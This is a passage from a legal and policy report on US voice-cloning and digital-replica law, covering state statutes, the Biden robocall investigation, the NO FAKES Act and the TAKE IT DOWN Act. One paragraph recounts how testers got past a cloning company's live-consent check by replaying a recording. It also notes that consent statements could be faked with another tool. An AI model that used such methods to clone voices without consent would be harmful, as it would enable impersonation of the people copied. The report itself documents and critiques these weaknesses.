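Other states have passed narrower laws. Several regulate contracts or protect the dead, and do little for a living person whose voice or likeness a stranger has copied.

| Law | What it covers | Who bears the consequences | Knowledge required | Remedy | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2602 | Contract terms that let a digital replica replace a person's work without a reasonably specific description of its uses, if no lawyer or union negotiated the replica terms for them | The hiring party | None | The term is unenforceable | 1 January 2025 |
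| California AB 1836 | Making or distributing a digital replica of a dead personality in an audiovisual work or sound recording without the rights holder's consent | Whoever makes or distributes it | None stated | $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater | 1 January 2025 |
| Illinois HB 4875 | Distributing a recording or audiovisual work that contains an unauthorised digital replica | The distributor, and anyone who materially helps | The distributor must act knowingly; a helper needs actual knowledge of the infringement | Actual damages and profits, or $1,000 if greater; punitive damages if wilful | 1 January 2025 |
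| New York performers' contracts law | Much the same contract terms as AB 2602 | The hiring party | None | The term is void | 1 January 2025 |
| New York synthetic performers law | Failing to disclose a computer-made performer in an advert | Whoever produces or creates the advert | Actual knowledge | Civil penalty of $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation | June 2026 |
| New York law on the dead | Commercial use of a dead personality's voice or likeness, and some uses of dead performers' digital replicas, without consent | Whoever uses it | No general requirement | $2,000 or compensatory damages, whichever is greater, plus profits | May 2021; amended December 2025 |

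The contract laws address actors' worry that a studio will slip a vague clause about replicas into a standard contract and then never need to hire them again. These laws would not have helped Lehrman and Linnea Sage much, because Lovo did not rely on such a clause.

New York's advertising law, the newest of these to take effect, requires advertisers to tell consumers when an actor in an advert does not exist. Its name is misleading in this context, because a "synthetic performer" is a computer-made figure that viewers would not recognise as any identifiable real performer. An advert that clones a real actor falls under the older publicity law instead.

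California now gives some dead people stronger protection against digital replicas than it gives living people. Under AB 1836, an estate can claim at least $10,000 when someone puts a dead star's digital replica in a film, without proving that the filmmaker knew the estate had refused. A living Californian who sues under section 3344 must prove that the use was knowing, and the minimum award is much lower. One explanation is that living actors can bargain over their replicas, but that doesn't help people who have no contract with whoever copied them.

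Illinois's law comes closest to Tennessee's and also covers publication outside advertising. Tennessee's tool clause depends on what the product is mainly for, whereas Illinois makes a person liable for materially contributing to, inducing or facilitating a violation after learning that someone else is infringing. A general cloning service that kept serving a customer after receiving solid proof of the customer's infringement could therefore be liable in Illinois, even if most of its business was legitimate. A developer that had already released an open-weight model would be in a different position, because it could not cut off a user after learning of the infringement.

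### The patchwork and the attempts to override it

State digital replica laws mostly require consent, and a company with clear written permission for a stated use will satisfy most of them. The burden of complying with different state laws is therefore easy to exaggerate, though companies do have to pay someone to follow the differences in the table. Developers object that they release one product nationwide and cannot sensibly build a different version for every state. Compliance is harder for suppliers of general tools, who do not deal with the person copied and face one test in Tennessee and another in Illinois.

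The states reply that Congress has left them to regulate AI. In May 2025, forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a ban on enforcing state AI laws, arguing that it would remove protections without replacing them. The US Copyright Office had taken a similar view in its 2024 report on replica laws. In a passage quoted by Authors Alliance, an American authors' group, the Office recommended a federal law but advised "against full preemption of state laws", meaning that the federal law should not displace them entirely.

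The ban, part of a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed that month, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ELVIS Act contributed directly to the ban's defeat. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who feared her state would be unable to enforce the Act, negotiated a five-year version with an exemption for likeness laws. The exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and she withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

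President Trump then turned to an executive order, signed in December 2025, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous. The order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a particular law was invalid. Congress has still not passed a general override of state AI laws. In *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), the law firm Manatt advised in May that state publicity laws remained available while Congress considered a federal right. The bill that would create that right has its own override clause.

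If Congress overrides state "AI laws", how much of Tennessee's ELVIS Act survives will depend on the wording of the override. The Act never uses the term "artificial intelligence", and its advertising and publication clauses apply equally to a tribute singer and a voice clone, so Tennessee could argue that those clauses are ordinary publicity law. The tool clause is more vulnerable because it regulates people who supply "an algorithm" or "software", the suppliers an override would be meant to protect.

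## The New Hampshire robocall: how a cloned voice was traced to a person

To use any of these state laws, a claimant first has to find out who made or published the clone. Investigators did this in less than three weeks for a January 2024 clone of the sitting president's voice.

On the evening of Sunday 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received phone calls in a voice like Joe Biden's. The voice used Biden's catchphrase, "malarkey", and told them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was responsible for the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, later obtained his emails.

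According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on the Saturday morning. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024) identifies the acquaintance as Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician. Carpenter made the audio with ElevenLabs' software and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid him $150 through the payment app Venmo.

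Kramer also made the calls display the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, which he had found in public election filings. Sullivan was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden (Fortune, 2024). The recording told people to call her number if they wanted no more calls, so strangers phoned her during dinner that Sunday. She complained to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

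### Following the calls back

Investigators can trace a call even if it is "spoofed", meaning that it displays a false number, because spoofing does not change the phone companies' own records. A call often passes through several carriers, and each can look up which company or customer handed it over. Investigators can start with a call someone received and work backwards through these records. Carpenter says Kramer told him, wrongly, that nobody could trace the robocall because it was spoofed.

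The Industry Traceback Group, the phone industry's consortium for tracing illegal calls, traced the calls to Lingo Telecom, the first carrier to handle many of them. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation. Life said that a related company, Voice Broadcasting, had used its equipment to make 9,581 calls in about an hour, and that Kramer was Voice Broadcasting's client. Life's answers to the FCC's subpoena are dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls. Carpenter did not tell his story to NBC News until 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

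The call records identified Kramer, and his messages showed what he intended. Using subpoenas, the FCC obtained his instructions to Voice Broadcasting, including the time of the calls, the list of voters and the false number. It also obtained a text he had sent Carpenter on the Monday, with a link to a news story and the word "shhhhhhh". A private claimant would normally have had to file a lawsuit before it could subpoena such records, a problem that the subpoenas in the proposed NO FAKES Act are meant to ease.

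American carriers must attach a digital rating to internet-based calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. An A rating means the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the displayed number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it has no relationship with the caller. Lingo wrongly gave an A to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls, according to the FCC's *Order* (2024) settling the case against it. It had relied on Life's promise to check its own clients' numbers and on their 16 years of business together. Lingo agreed to tighten its checks and pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed. Because the violation was the incorrect rating, Lingo would have been equally liable if Kramer had used his own voice.

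### Telephone law and the unpaid fine

On 8 February, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called. The ruling added little in this case, because the Act already covered Kramer's message as a recording. It matters more for a clone that holds a live conversation, because that speech isn't prerecorded. Since consent must come from the person called, Biden's permission would not have made the calls legal.

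The FCC did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking that Act, as Inside Global Tech (2024) points out. It fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying false caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence that he meant to deceive voters, but the offence was displaying a false number. If he had displayed his own number, the caller ID law would not have applied, however convincing the voice was.

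The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls and set a penalty of $1,000 for each. It then doubled the total to $6 million because Kramer had acted deliberately and caused substantial harm. He has refused to pay, according to an Associated Press report in Insurance Journal (2025).

He does not yet have to pay the fine. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) upheld the FCC's power to issue such fines without a jury, but only because the fines are not binding. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case from scratch, before a jury if the defendant wants one. Until it wins, the recipient owes nothing and no interest builds up. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) predicts that more recipients may now decline to pay.

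The department sometimes sues. In 2021, it sued another spoofer, Scott Rhodes, eight months after the FCC fined him, and a judge eventually ordered him to pay the full $9.9 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department has until September 2029 to sue Kramer and does not appear to have done so.

### The acquittal and the voters' lawsuit

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression, a felony, and for impersonating a candidate, and he faced decades in prison. At his trial in June 2025, he admitted organising the calls and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. He argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll, held against the national party's wishes. Biden had not put his name on the ballot, which made it easier to question whether he was a candidate. The jury acquitted Kramer on all charges, as New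 Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, had also sued Kramer and the phone companies. Kramer never responded, so the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire accepted the facts they alleged. Its *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found him liable under the federal Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two New Hampshire election laws. One of the state laws requires recorded political messages to identify who is behind them, and the other forbids misrepresenting where a political call comes from. Kramer's acquittal did not block the civil claims, because they rested on different statutes and required less proof. He was liable even though he had not dialled the numbers himself, because the companies had acted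 on his behalf.

The statutes entitled each voter to $500 under the telephone law and $2,000 under the state laws. The court tripled the total to $7,500 each because Kramer had acted knowingly. None of the three had believed the caller was Biden, and all had voted. They would have struggled to prove any financial loss, so the fixed sums made the claim possible.

A district judge accepted the recommendation in November 2025 and banned Kramer from making similar calls nationwide. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the $22,500 because a jury had already acquitted him. This is a poor legal argument. Unlike the FCC's fine, the judgment is binding, so the voters can ask the court to help them collect. Life and Voice Broadcasting had settled by agreeing to a plan to prevent misleading robocalls, according to the League of Women Voters.

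The right of publicity played no part in these cases. Biden was not a claimant, and Kramer was not using Biden's voice to sell anything. The telephone and election laws protected the people who heard the clone. This made the cases simpler, because the voters did not need to prove that Biden owned his voice or that it had a market value. But the same laws would give Biden little help if someone posted a clone of him online that had nothing to do with phones or elections.

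### A Maryland principal and Marco Rubio

The same month, staff at Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, received an email with a recording of what sounded like their principal, Eric Eiswert, making racist and antisemitic remarks. The recording spread on social media, and Eiswert received threats and had to leave the school. In April 2024, police charged the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, whom Eiswert had been investigating over the use of school money.

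Forensic experts concluded that the recording was AI-generated, but that did not show who had made it. Police linked Darien to it through records of the email account that sent it, including a phone number and internet addresses. They also said he had used the school's network to look for AI tools. In April 2025, he was convicted of disrupting school operations and sentenced to four months in jail after taking an Alford plea, which lets a defendant accept a conviction without admitting guilt. As in New Hampshire, prosecutors relied on an offence that was not specific to voice cloning.

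Investigators have had less visible success finding whoever impersonated Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. In June 2025, someone opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under the name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". According to a State Department cable that The Washington Post reported on that July, the impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing, and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails. US officials said they did not know who was responsible, and no one appears to have been publicly identified since.

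The difference is probably the records available to investigators, not the quality of the clone. Kramer hired an American company that kept his instructions, and Darien's email provider had information that led back to him. Signal deliberately keeps very little about its users. In response to past subpoenas, it has handed over little more than the dates when an account was opened and last connected. Investigators can start with the phone number required to open an account, but a disposable or foreign number may not lead them to a person. Intelligence agencies may know more than they have made public.

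### What cloning companies check

If the way a cloned voice was delivered doesn't reveal who was behind it, investigators may have to ask the company whose tool made the clone. Consumer Reports' 2025 test of six companies' products suggests that some companies could tell them very little. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify relied on users ticking a box to confirm consent. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read out a consent statement, which is harder to fake, but someone could use a less careful company's tool to generate that statement in the speaker's voice.

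A company can check consent without checking the customer's identity. Descript had the best consent check, but it was one of four companies, along with Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, that let people open an account with only a name or an email address. If investigators had traced a clip to one of those accounts, they might have found only an invented name. A paid account is more useful because a bank or card company has usually checked who the payer is.

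After the test, Lovo went bankrupt and, in July 2025, Meta bought the company behind PlayHT. Consumer Reports does not appear to have repeated the test, so it is unclear how much the other four companies have improved. Stricter checks would achieve less now than a few years ago, because people can avoid all six companies by running a model such as Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS themselves.

### Which records an open-weight model removes

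| Record | Its use in these cases | If the maker runs an open-weight model privately |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning company's account and usage logs | Not needed to find Kramer | No such record exists |
| Payment | Linked Kramer's family to Carpenter | No payment to a cloning company, but payments to helpers or callers remain |
| Emails and texts | Showed Kramer's instructions and intent | Remain if the maker works with other people |
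| Carriers' call logs | Led to Kramer | Remain |
| Account that sent the clip | Led to Darien; has not publicly led to anyone in the Rubio case | Remains, but may not identify anyone |

Kramer would still have been identified if he had used an open-weight model. The FCC relied on a security company's analysis of the audio and on Carpenter's interview to establish which tool had made the recording, but the phone companies could name their customer without knowing the tool. If Kramer had made the clone on his own laptop, there would have been no Venmo payment and no magician for NBC to interview, but Voice Broadcasting would still have had his order.

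The missing logs matter most when the clip is also delivered anonymously. Suppose someone clones a neighbour's voice with an open-weight model on a laptop and posts the clip through a throwaway account. The neighbour can't ask a court to make a cloning company identify the user, as they could if the clip came from a commercial tool, and the police can't search the laptop until they have a suspect. Phone calls from abroad can be hard to trace even when the caller used a commercial tool, because the trail may lead to a foreign carrier that has no obligation to answer the FCC.

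## The NO FAKES Act: a proposed federal right

The NO FAKES Act is a bill that would give the neighbour cloned through a throwaway account a federal claim and an inexpensive way to ask the platform who opened the account. Manatt counts the current version as the fourth in about three years. Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn introduced it on 20 May 2026 with 14 co-sponsors, and the 16 senators are split evenly between the parties. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) prints both texts, with the original struck out, so anyone looking up a clause needs the second.

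### A right that people can license but not sell

The bill would let every individual, famous or not, decide whether others may use a digital replica of their voice or appearance. A replica has to be "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" and readily identifiable as the person. The bill therefore would not cover human impersonators. Johnny Cash's estate could not have used it against Coca-Cola's tribute singer, and Bette Midler would still have had to rely on California common law.

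The right would be a form of property, but people could not sell it outright during their lifetime, and creditors could not take it from them in bankruptcy. They could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". A child's licence could last up to five years, would end when the child turned 18, and would need a court's approval. These limits would not apply if a union agreement covered digital replicas. After a licence expired, a studio could keep showing a film that already contained the replica if the licence terms allowed it, but would need a new licence to generate more performances.

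The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, warns that a background actor who signs a release on set, or someone who clicks through a platform's terms of service, could still lose control of their face for years. The rules on licences only partly answer this objection. In Paul Lehrman's case against Lovo, the judge accepted a Fiverr username as a signature, so a click might also count as one. A studio's lawyers would also have some room to interpret "reasonably specific" in the studio's favour.

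After a person dies, their heirs would hold the right for ten years. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they filed a notice with the Copyright Office and showed authorised public use in the previous two years. The committee's text makes renewal easy for performers' estates, because keeping a recording of the person's identifiable voice on sale counts as use. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so his heirs could register within 90 days of the law taking effect and keep the right until 2047. Most families have no such recording on sale and would probably lose the right after ten years.

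### The two forbidden acts

The first act the bill forbids is making an unauthorised replica available to the public. A person can be liable without advertising anything, making money or fooling anyone, and labelling the clip as AI-generated is no defence. As in Tennessee, keeping a clone private is not a violation, and the fake kidnapping call to Deborah Del Mastro probably isn't either. Joe Biden would have had a better argument against Steve Kramer, whose robocalls went to thousands of voters.

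The second is offering the public a product or service for copying specific people without authorisation. A product is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

- its maker primarily designed it to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals";
- it has only limited commercially significant use apart from that;
- its supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it for that purpose.

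Tennessee's ELVIS Act has only a "primary purpose or function" test, which no court has interpreted. The federal wording closely follows the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's 1998 ban on tools for breaking copy protection, so judges would have precedents to work from. In 2004, for example, a court stopped a company from selling DVD-copying software even though customers could use it lawfully. A website that advertises a menu of named singers would probably fail the marketing test, whatever else it offers. Lovo's "Kyle Snow" is a harder case because "specifically identified" sounds narrower than Tennessee's "identifiable", and Lovo never told customers that the voice was Lehrman's. Lehrman could reply that Lovo itself knew whom it had copied.

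The bill explicitly protects suppliers of general tools. Supplying a tool would not make them liable, directly or indirectly, for replicas that other people publish, unless the tool meets one of the three tests. This protection covers Mistral and Alibaba, whose open-weight models can copy anyone. It also appears to cover a company such as ElevenLabs even after it learns that a customer is publishing unauthorised clones. Illinois's law, by contrast, could make the company liable for continuing to help that customer.

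The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) is more pessimistic about the tool clause. Its response to the 2025 version, *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, warns that the clause could catch small developers whose models "sometimes output a voice or face that resembles a real person". The current text doesn't support that reading, because an occasional resemblance doesn't show that anyone designed or marketed the model to copy a specific person.

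### What the defendant must have known

Most defendants would be liable under the bill only if they actually knew that the material was an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out. The Berlin court made the YouTuber pay a licence fee regardless of knowledge, but under the NO FAKES Act Manfred Lehmann would have had to show that the YouTuber knew or had deliberately avoided finding out. People and companies that are not online services would also escape liability if they took the material down as soon as feasible after learning that it was an unauthorised replica. Someone whose AI agent posted a clone unasked might not know that it existed.

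A platform becomes liable only after it receives a valid notice or a court order about the material, or deliberately avoids receiving one. For app stores, cloud storage and similar services, this rule applies only to material that other people put there. The rule has no such limit for social media and video sites, so a site could argue that it is entitled to a notice even about a replica it made and posted itself. The sponsors seem unlikely to have intended that result.

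The committee added a defence for publishers when the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person either has no public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. An unknown teacher who happens to sound like a synthetic narrator would have no claim. David Greene, who says Google's NotebookLM copied his voice, is well known and has earned his living from it, so Google could not use this defence even if its paid actor simply sounds like him. Google could still argue that it did not know its AI host was a replica of Greene. The bill leaves unclear whether an actor who naturally sounds like a celebrity could license an AI version of their own voice.

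### Notice, removal and re-uploads

The takedown procedure resembles the one in US copyright law:

1. The person copied, or someone acting for them, sends a signed notice to the contact that the platform has registered with the Copyright Office. It identifies the person and the clip's location, and states a good-faith belief that the clip is an unauthorised replica and that no exception applies.
2. The platform removes the clip "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and tells both sides. There is no fixed deadline like the 48 hours in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.
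3. Sites that mainly carry users' uploads, and some music services, also remove later uploads that match the clip's digital fingerprint.
4. The uploader can send a counter-notice, with a signature witnessed by a notary and a statement under penalty of perjury. The uploader must give an address and agree to face a lawsuit in federal court.
5. The platform may then restore the clip, but has to wait at least 14 days.
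6. If the person copied sues, the clip must stay down or come down again.

The counter-notice is new in 2026. Manatt notes that earlier versions of the bill gave uploaders no formal way to contest a removal. Having to get a notary's signature is inconvenient for someone defending a joke, and the platform can decline to restore the clip even after receiving the notarized counter-notice.

The third step can miss copies that have been altered even slightly. The bill defines a digital fingerprint as an identifier "created by a cryptographic hash function (or similar function)", or by another technique that the platform chooses. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. Identical files always get the same code, and different files practically never do. Trimming half a second from a clip or saving it at a lower quality therefore changes its code, so it no longer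 matches the original.

A platform could choose a more tolerant method, such as recording which sound frequencies are loudest at each moment. This would recognise a compressed or slightly shortened copy, but it would not reliably recognise a new clone of the same person's voice. Mistral's Voxtral, for instance, builds the sound of each slice of speech from random noise, so asking it for the same sentence twice can produce two different recordings. The uploader can also change the words.

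The duty covers only other copies of "the work" identified in the notice, and a new clip is a different work, so better matching software would not solve this. To catch the new clip, a platform would have to search for the person's voice, which would also turn up their real interviews, licensed replicas and parodies. The bill's definition rules out such loose matching, since it must be "effectively certain" that a fingerprint will not match different material. The person would therefore have to find each new version and send another notice, while someone determined could produce new versions in seconds. Copies already on the site when the platform processes the first notice also need their own notices.

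Critics have exaggerated this duty. Before the committee vote, EFF wrote that platforms would have to filter "anything that might be a digital replica". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly describes broad filters that remove all current and future content containing the replica. The committee's text requires neither kind of filtering, and it states that platforms otherwise have no duty to monitor for replicas. A cautious platform might still filter more than the bill requires.

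### Finding the uploader

The subpoena clause and the Section 230 clause remain in the committee's text. To get a subpoena, the person copied would file three documents with the clerk of any federal district court: a copy of the takedown notice, a draft subpoena, and a sworn statement that they will use the information only to protect their rights under the Act. If the papers are in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena "expeditiously", without a judge reviewing the claim or anyone filing a lawsuit first. The online service would then have to disclose any information it has that could identify the uploader.

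This would be quick and cheap, but it could miss the kinds of sources that gave the New Hampshire investigators their best evidence. The subpoena goes only to "online services". Sites that mainly host user uploads always count, but most other internet companies count only if they have chosen to register a contact with the Copyright Office. A cloning company could keep its customer records beyond the subpoena's reach by not registering. An internet provider could do the same, which matters because a platform may know only the internet address from which someone opened an account. The claimant would then need an ordinary lawsuit to turn that address into a name. If the uploader had used a throwaway account and a service that hides internet addresses, the subpoena might produce nothing useful.

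One of the strongest objections to the bill is that this procedure is too easy. Courts usually require some evidence, or weigh the speaker's interest in anonymity, before they unmask an anonymous critic in a civil case. The Cato Institute notes that the bill requires neither. EFF, writing about the 2025 version, says that people have already abused the equivalent procedure in copyright law to identify and silence critics. A politician who disliked an anonymous parody could send a notice, assert that the parody exception does not apply, and ask for the author's name. The bill penalizes lying in the notice, but that would not restore the author's anonymity. A short review by a judge would remove much of this danger and place little burden on honest claimants.

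The bill's Section 230 clause classifies the new federal right as intellectual property, so platforms could not use Section 230 to avoid claims under it, and the appeals courts' disagreement over state publicity rights would not affect those claims.

State law would mostly survive. The bill overrides state claims about digital replicas only in "expressive works", which it does not define but which presumably include songs and films. Even there, it exempts laws that existed on 2 January 2025, as well as laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Tennessee's Act was already in force by that date, and Illinois's law had taken effect the day before. New York amended its law on dead performers in December 2025, too late for the exemption, so the federal right might override some of what the amendments added. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, complains that the bill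 "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised". That is a fair description, although people in Tennessee and Illinois may prefer to keep their state protections.

### What a violation would cost

A claimant could recover either their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. For publishing replicas, the fixed sums are:

| Defendant | Fixed sum | For 40 different clips |
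|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $200,000 |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $1 million |
| Online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work | $1 million |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 for each display, copy, transmission or instance, up to $750,000 per work | Up to $30 million |

A platform that made no good-faith effort would reach the $750,000 cap with 150 instances of one clip. If a court counted each viewing as a separate display or transmission, 150 views would be enough. A site that hosts user uploads would be presumed to have made no good-faith effort if it failed to register a contact with the Copyright Office within 90 days.

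The tool clause sets similar sums, but per product. Someone who trained a model to imitate one singer and posted the file online would owe $5,000, however many people downloaded it, unless the singer could prove greater losses or profits. That may not deter an uploader with a large following, although a court could add punitive damages for wilful conduct. A winning claimant would recover lawyers' fees, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the claim was in bad faith.

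The fixed sums would help people whose voices, unlike Lehmann's, have no market price, but they are modest when a single clip does a lot of harm. Under the bill, Biden could have claimed $5,000 from Kramer for one recorded message, less than the $7,500 that a court awarded to each of three voters who received it.

### The free-speech dispute

Most older publicity laws concern adverts and merchandise, which courts allow to be regulated more than politics or art. The NO FAKES Act would also cover political and artistic uses, so its exceptions matter a great deal. They protect news reports, documentaries and biographical works, fleeting uses, and commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. None applies to sexually explicit replicas.

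FIRE gives the example of a teacher who shows fourth-graders an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The 2026 bill mostly resolves this case by exempting accredited non-profit schools and their employees when they have no commercial purpose. FIRE's other example, a documentary maker who fills gaps in archive footage, remains a problem because the documentary exception does not apply if the replica creates a false impression that the work is authentic and that the person took part. A filmmaker who repairs damaged footage usually wants the repair to be invisible.

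The conditions attached to satire are vaguer. Satire must be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", and the Cato Institute notes that the First Amendment imposes neither condition. Cato also reports that Senator Peter Welch, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the committee it was needed to stop an AI-generated advert attacking Becca Balint, a member of Congress from his state and a sponsor of the House version, because the advert "was not satire". The advert may well have been misleading, but criticism of elected politicians is the speech that American courts protect most strongly. Welch's statement gives critics good reason to think the bill would stop attack adverts.

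Platforms would also have a reason to remove lawful clips. Removing a parody after a notice costs a platform almost nothing, while leaving it up could cost at least $25,000 plus the other side's lawyers' fees if a court rules against the platform. A platform that reasonably believes a clip is not a digital replica owes only actual damages, but EFF notes that a reasonable belief that the clip is satire gets no similar protection. The maximum of $750,000 per work applies only to platforms that made no good-faith effort to comply, so EFF overstates the risk when it says that any platform that guesses wrong faces that sum. But compliance includes removing clips after a valid notice, so a platform that refused to remove a parody could not be certain of owing only the lower sum.

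It is hard to predict how many notices would be abusive. The Cato Institute cites studies of copyright takedowns in which between 5% and 70% of notices were false or improper. That range is too wide to support a precise estimate for the NO FAKES Act, but even 5% would mean many wrongful complaints on a large platform.

The sponsors reply that the bill is aimed at fraud and exploitation. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Blackburn told senators that it would not threaten free speech and would help stop online scams that would be illegal offline. The bill's penalty for false notices is a better answer. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents in a notice that a clip is unauthorised, or that no exception applies, would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation.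 Copyright law sets no fixed sum for false notices. But under the bill the uploader would have to sue to collect, and many people would let a joke stay offline rather than go to court.

CQ-Roll Call (2026) reports that TikTok and YouTube have endorsed the bill, and that an open letter from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supporting it has more than 16,000 signatures. Both platforms already run large takedown systems, so the new duties would probably cost them less than they would cost a small rival.

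### Kohls v. Bonta

The court case that comes closest to testing these arguments concerns two California laws on election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who posts videos as "Mr Reagan", made a mock campaign advert with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. He and several others, including the satirical website The Babylon Bee, challenged both laws in a federal court in Sacramento.

California's AB 2839 let people sue over "materially deceptive" election content and allowed satire only with a label. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, and on 29 August 2025 he permanently barred enforcement of all of it in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025), he found that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but that the law was not the least restrictive way to protect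 it and both censored and compelled speech. He wrote that California "cannot preemptively sterilize political content" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). He also found the law too vague. According to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a summary by Kohls's lawyers, the state could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it.

The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block deceptive content about candidates. Mendez held that Section 230 overrode the entire statute, as the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reported. He did not rule on the free-speech question.

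The ruling on AB 2655 would not help anyone challenge the NO FAKES Act, because Section 230 is an ordinary federal statute and Congress can make exceptions to it, as the bill does.

The ruling on AB 2839 is more relevant. The NO FAKES Act treats satirists better than California did, because it does not make them label their work. But a court that found California's standards too vague could also object to the vagueness of "bona fide" and "the public interest". Supporters would answer that the bill protects people's control over their own identity and does not single out political speech. They could cite a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court let a human cannonball sue a television station for broadcasting his entire act. That precedent helps a singer whose clone competes with her records more than it helps a politician who dislikes a fake speech. A court might therefore uphold the law in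 general but refuse to apply it to political satire.

The rulings come from one trial judge, Mendez, and California appealed in September 2025. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) supported Kohls in March. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Blocked in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On 30 September, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but fails if one senator objects, and Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, did. Raw Story reports that he wanted more work on free speech and asked whether the bill might cover satire from sites such as The Onion, or the AI-generated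 images that President Trump shares. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee and offered to work with Blackburn on it. Sen. Chris Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

Another objection blocked the bill on 17 November, and neither chamber had passed it by early December. One senator's objection does not show that the bill lacks support, but getting past it would require a full debate and vote, and Senate floor time is scarce. An attempt to include the bill in a wider package on state AI laws and children's online safety also failed. If Congress does not pass it before the term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if the bill passed this month, it would take effect 180 days later and would not cover anything done before it became law, so Lehrman and Greene would have no claim under it for the past use of their voices.

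## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and removal on request

The NO FAKES Act is still pending in the Senate, but a federal law already provides for the removal of one kind of digital replica. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers nude and sexual images, whether from a camera or an AI model, that someone publishes without the consent of the person shown. Publishing one is now a federal crime, but the police still have to find whoever did it. Platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, which can work even if nobody ever learns who uploaded them.

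### What the Act makes a crime

The Act defines a "digital forgery" as an AI-made or altered intimate image that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. Its definition of "intimate" comes from a 2022 law and covers exposed genitals and sexually explicit conduct, among other things.

To convict someone over a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without the adult's consent, and that the defendant meant to cause harm or the image caused it. The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. The offence does not cover matters of public concern, or anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. If the image shows a child, prosecutors don't have to prove harm, but they must prove that the defendant meant to humiliate or harass the child or had a sexual motive.

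The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children. Threatening to publish an image to frighten or extort someone is also a crime. The Act does not criminalize making a forgery and keeping it private, or supplying the software.

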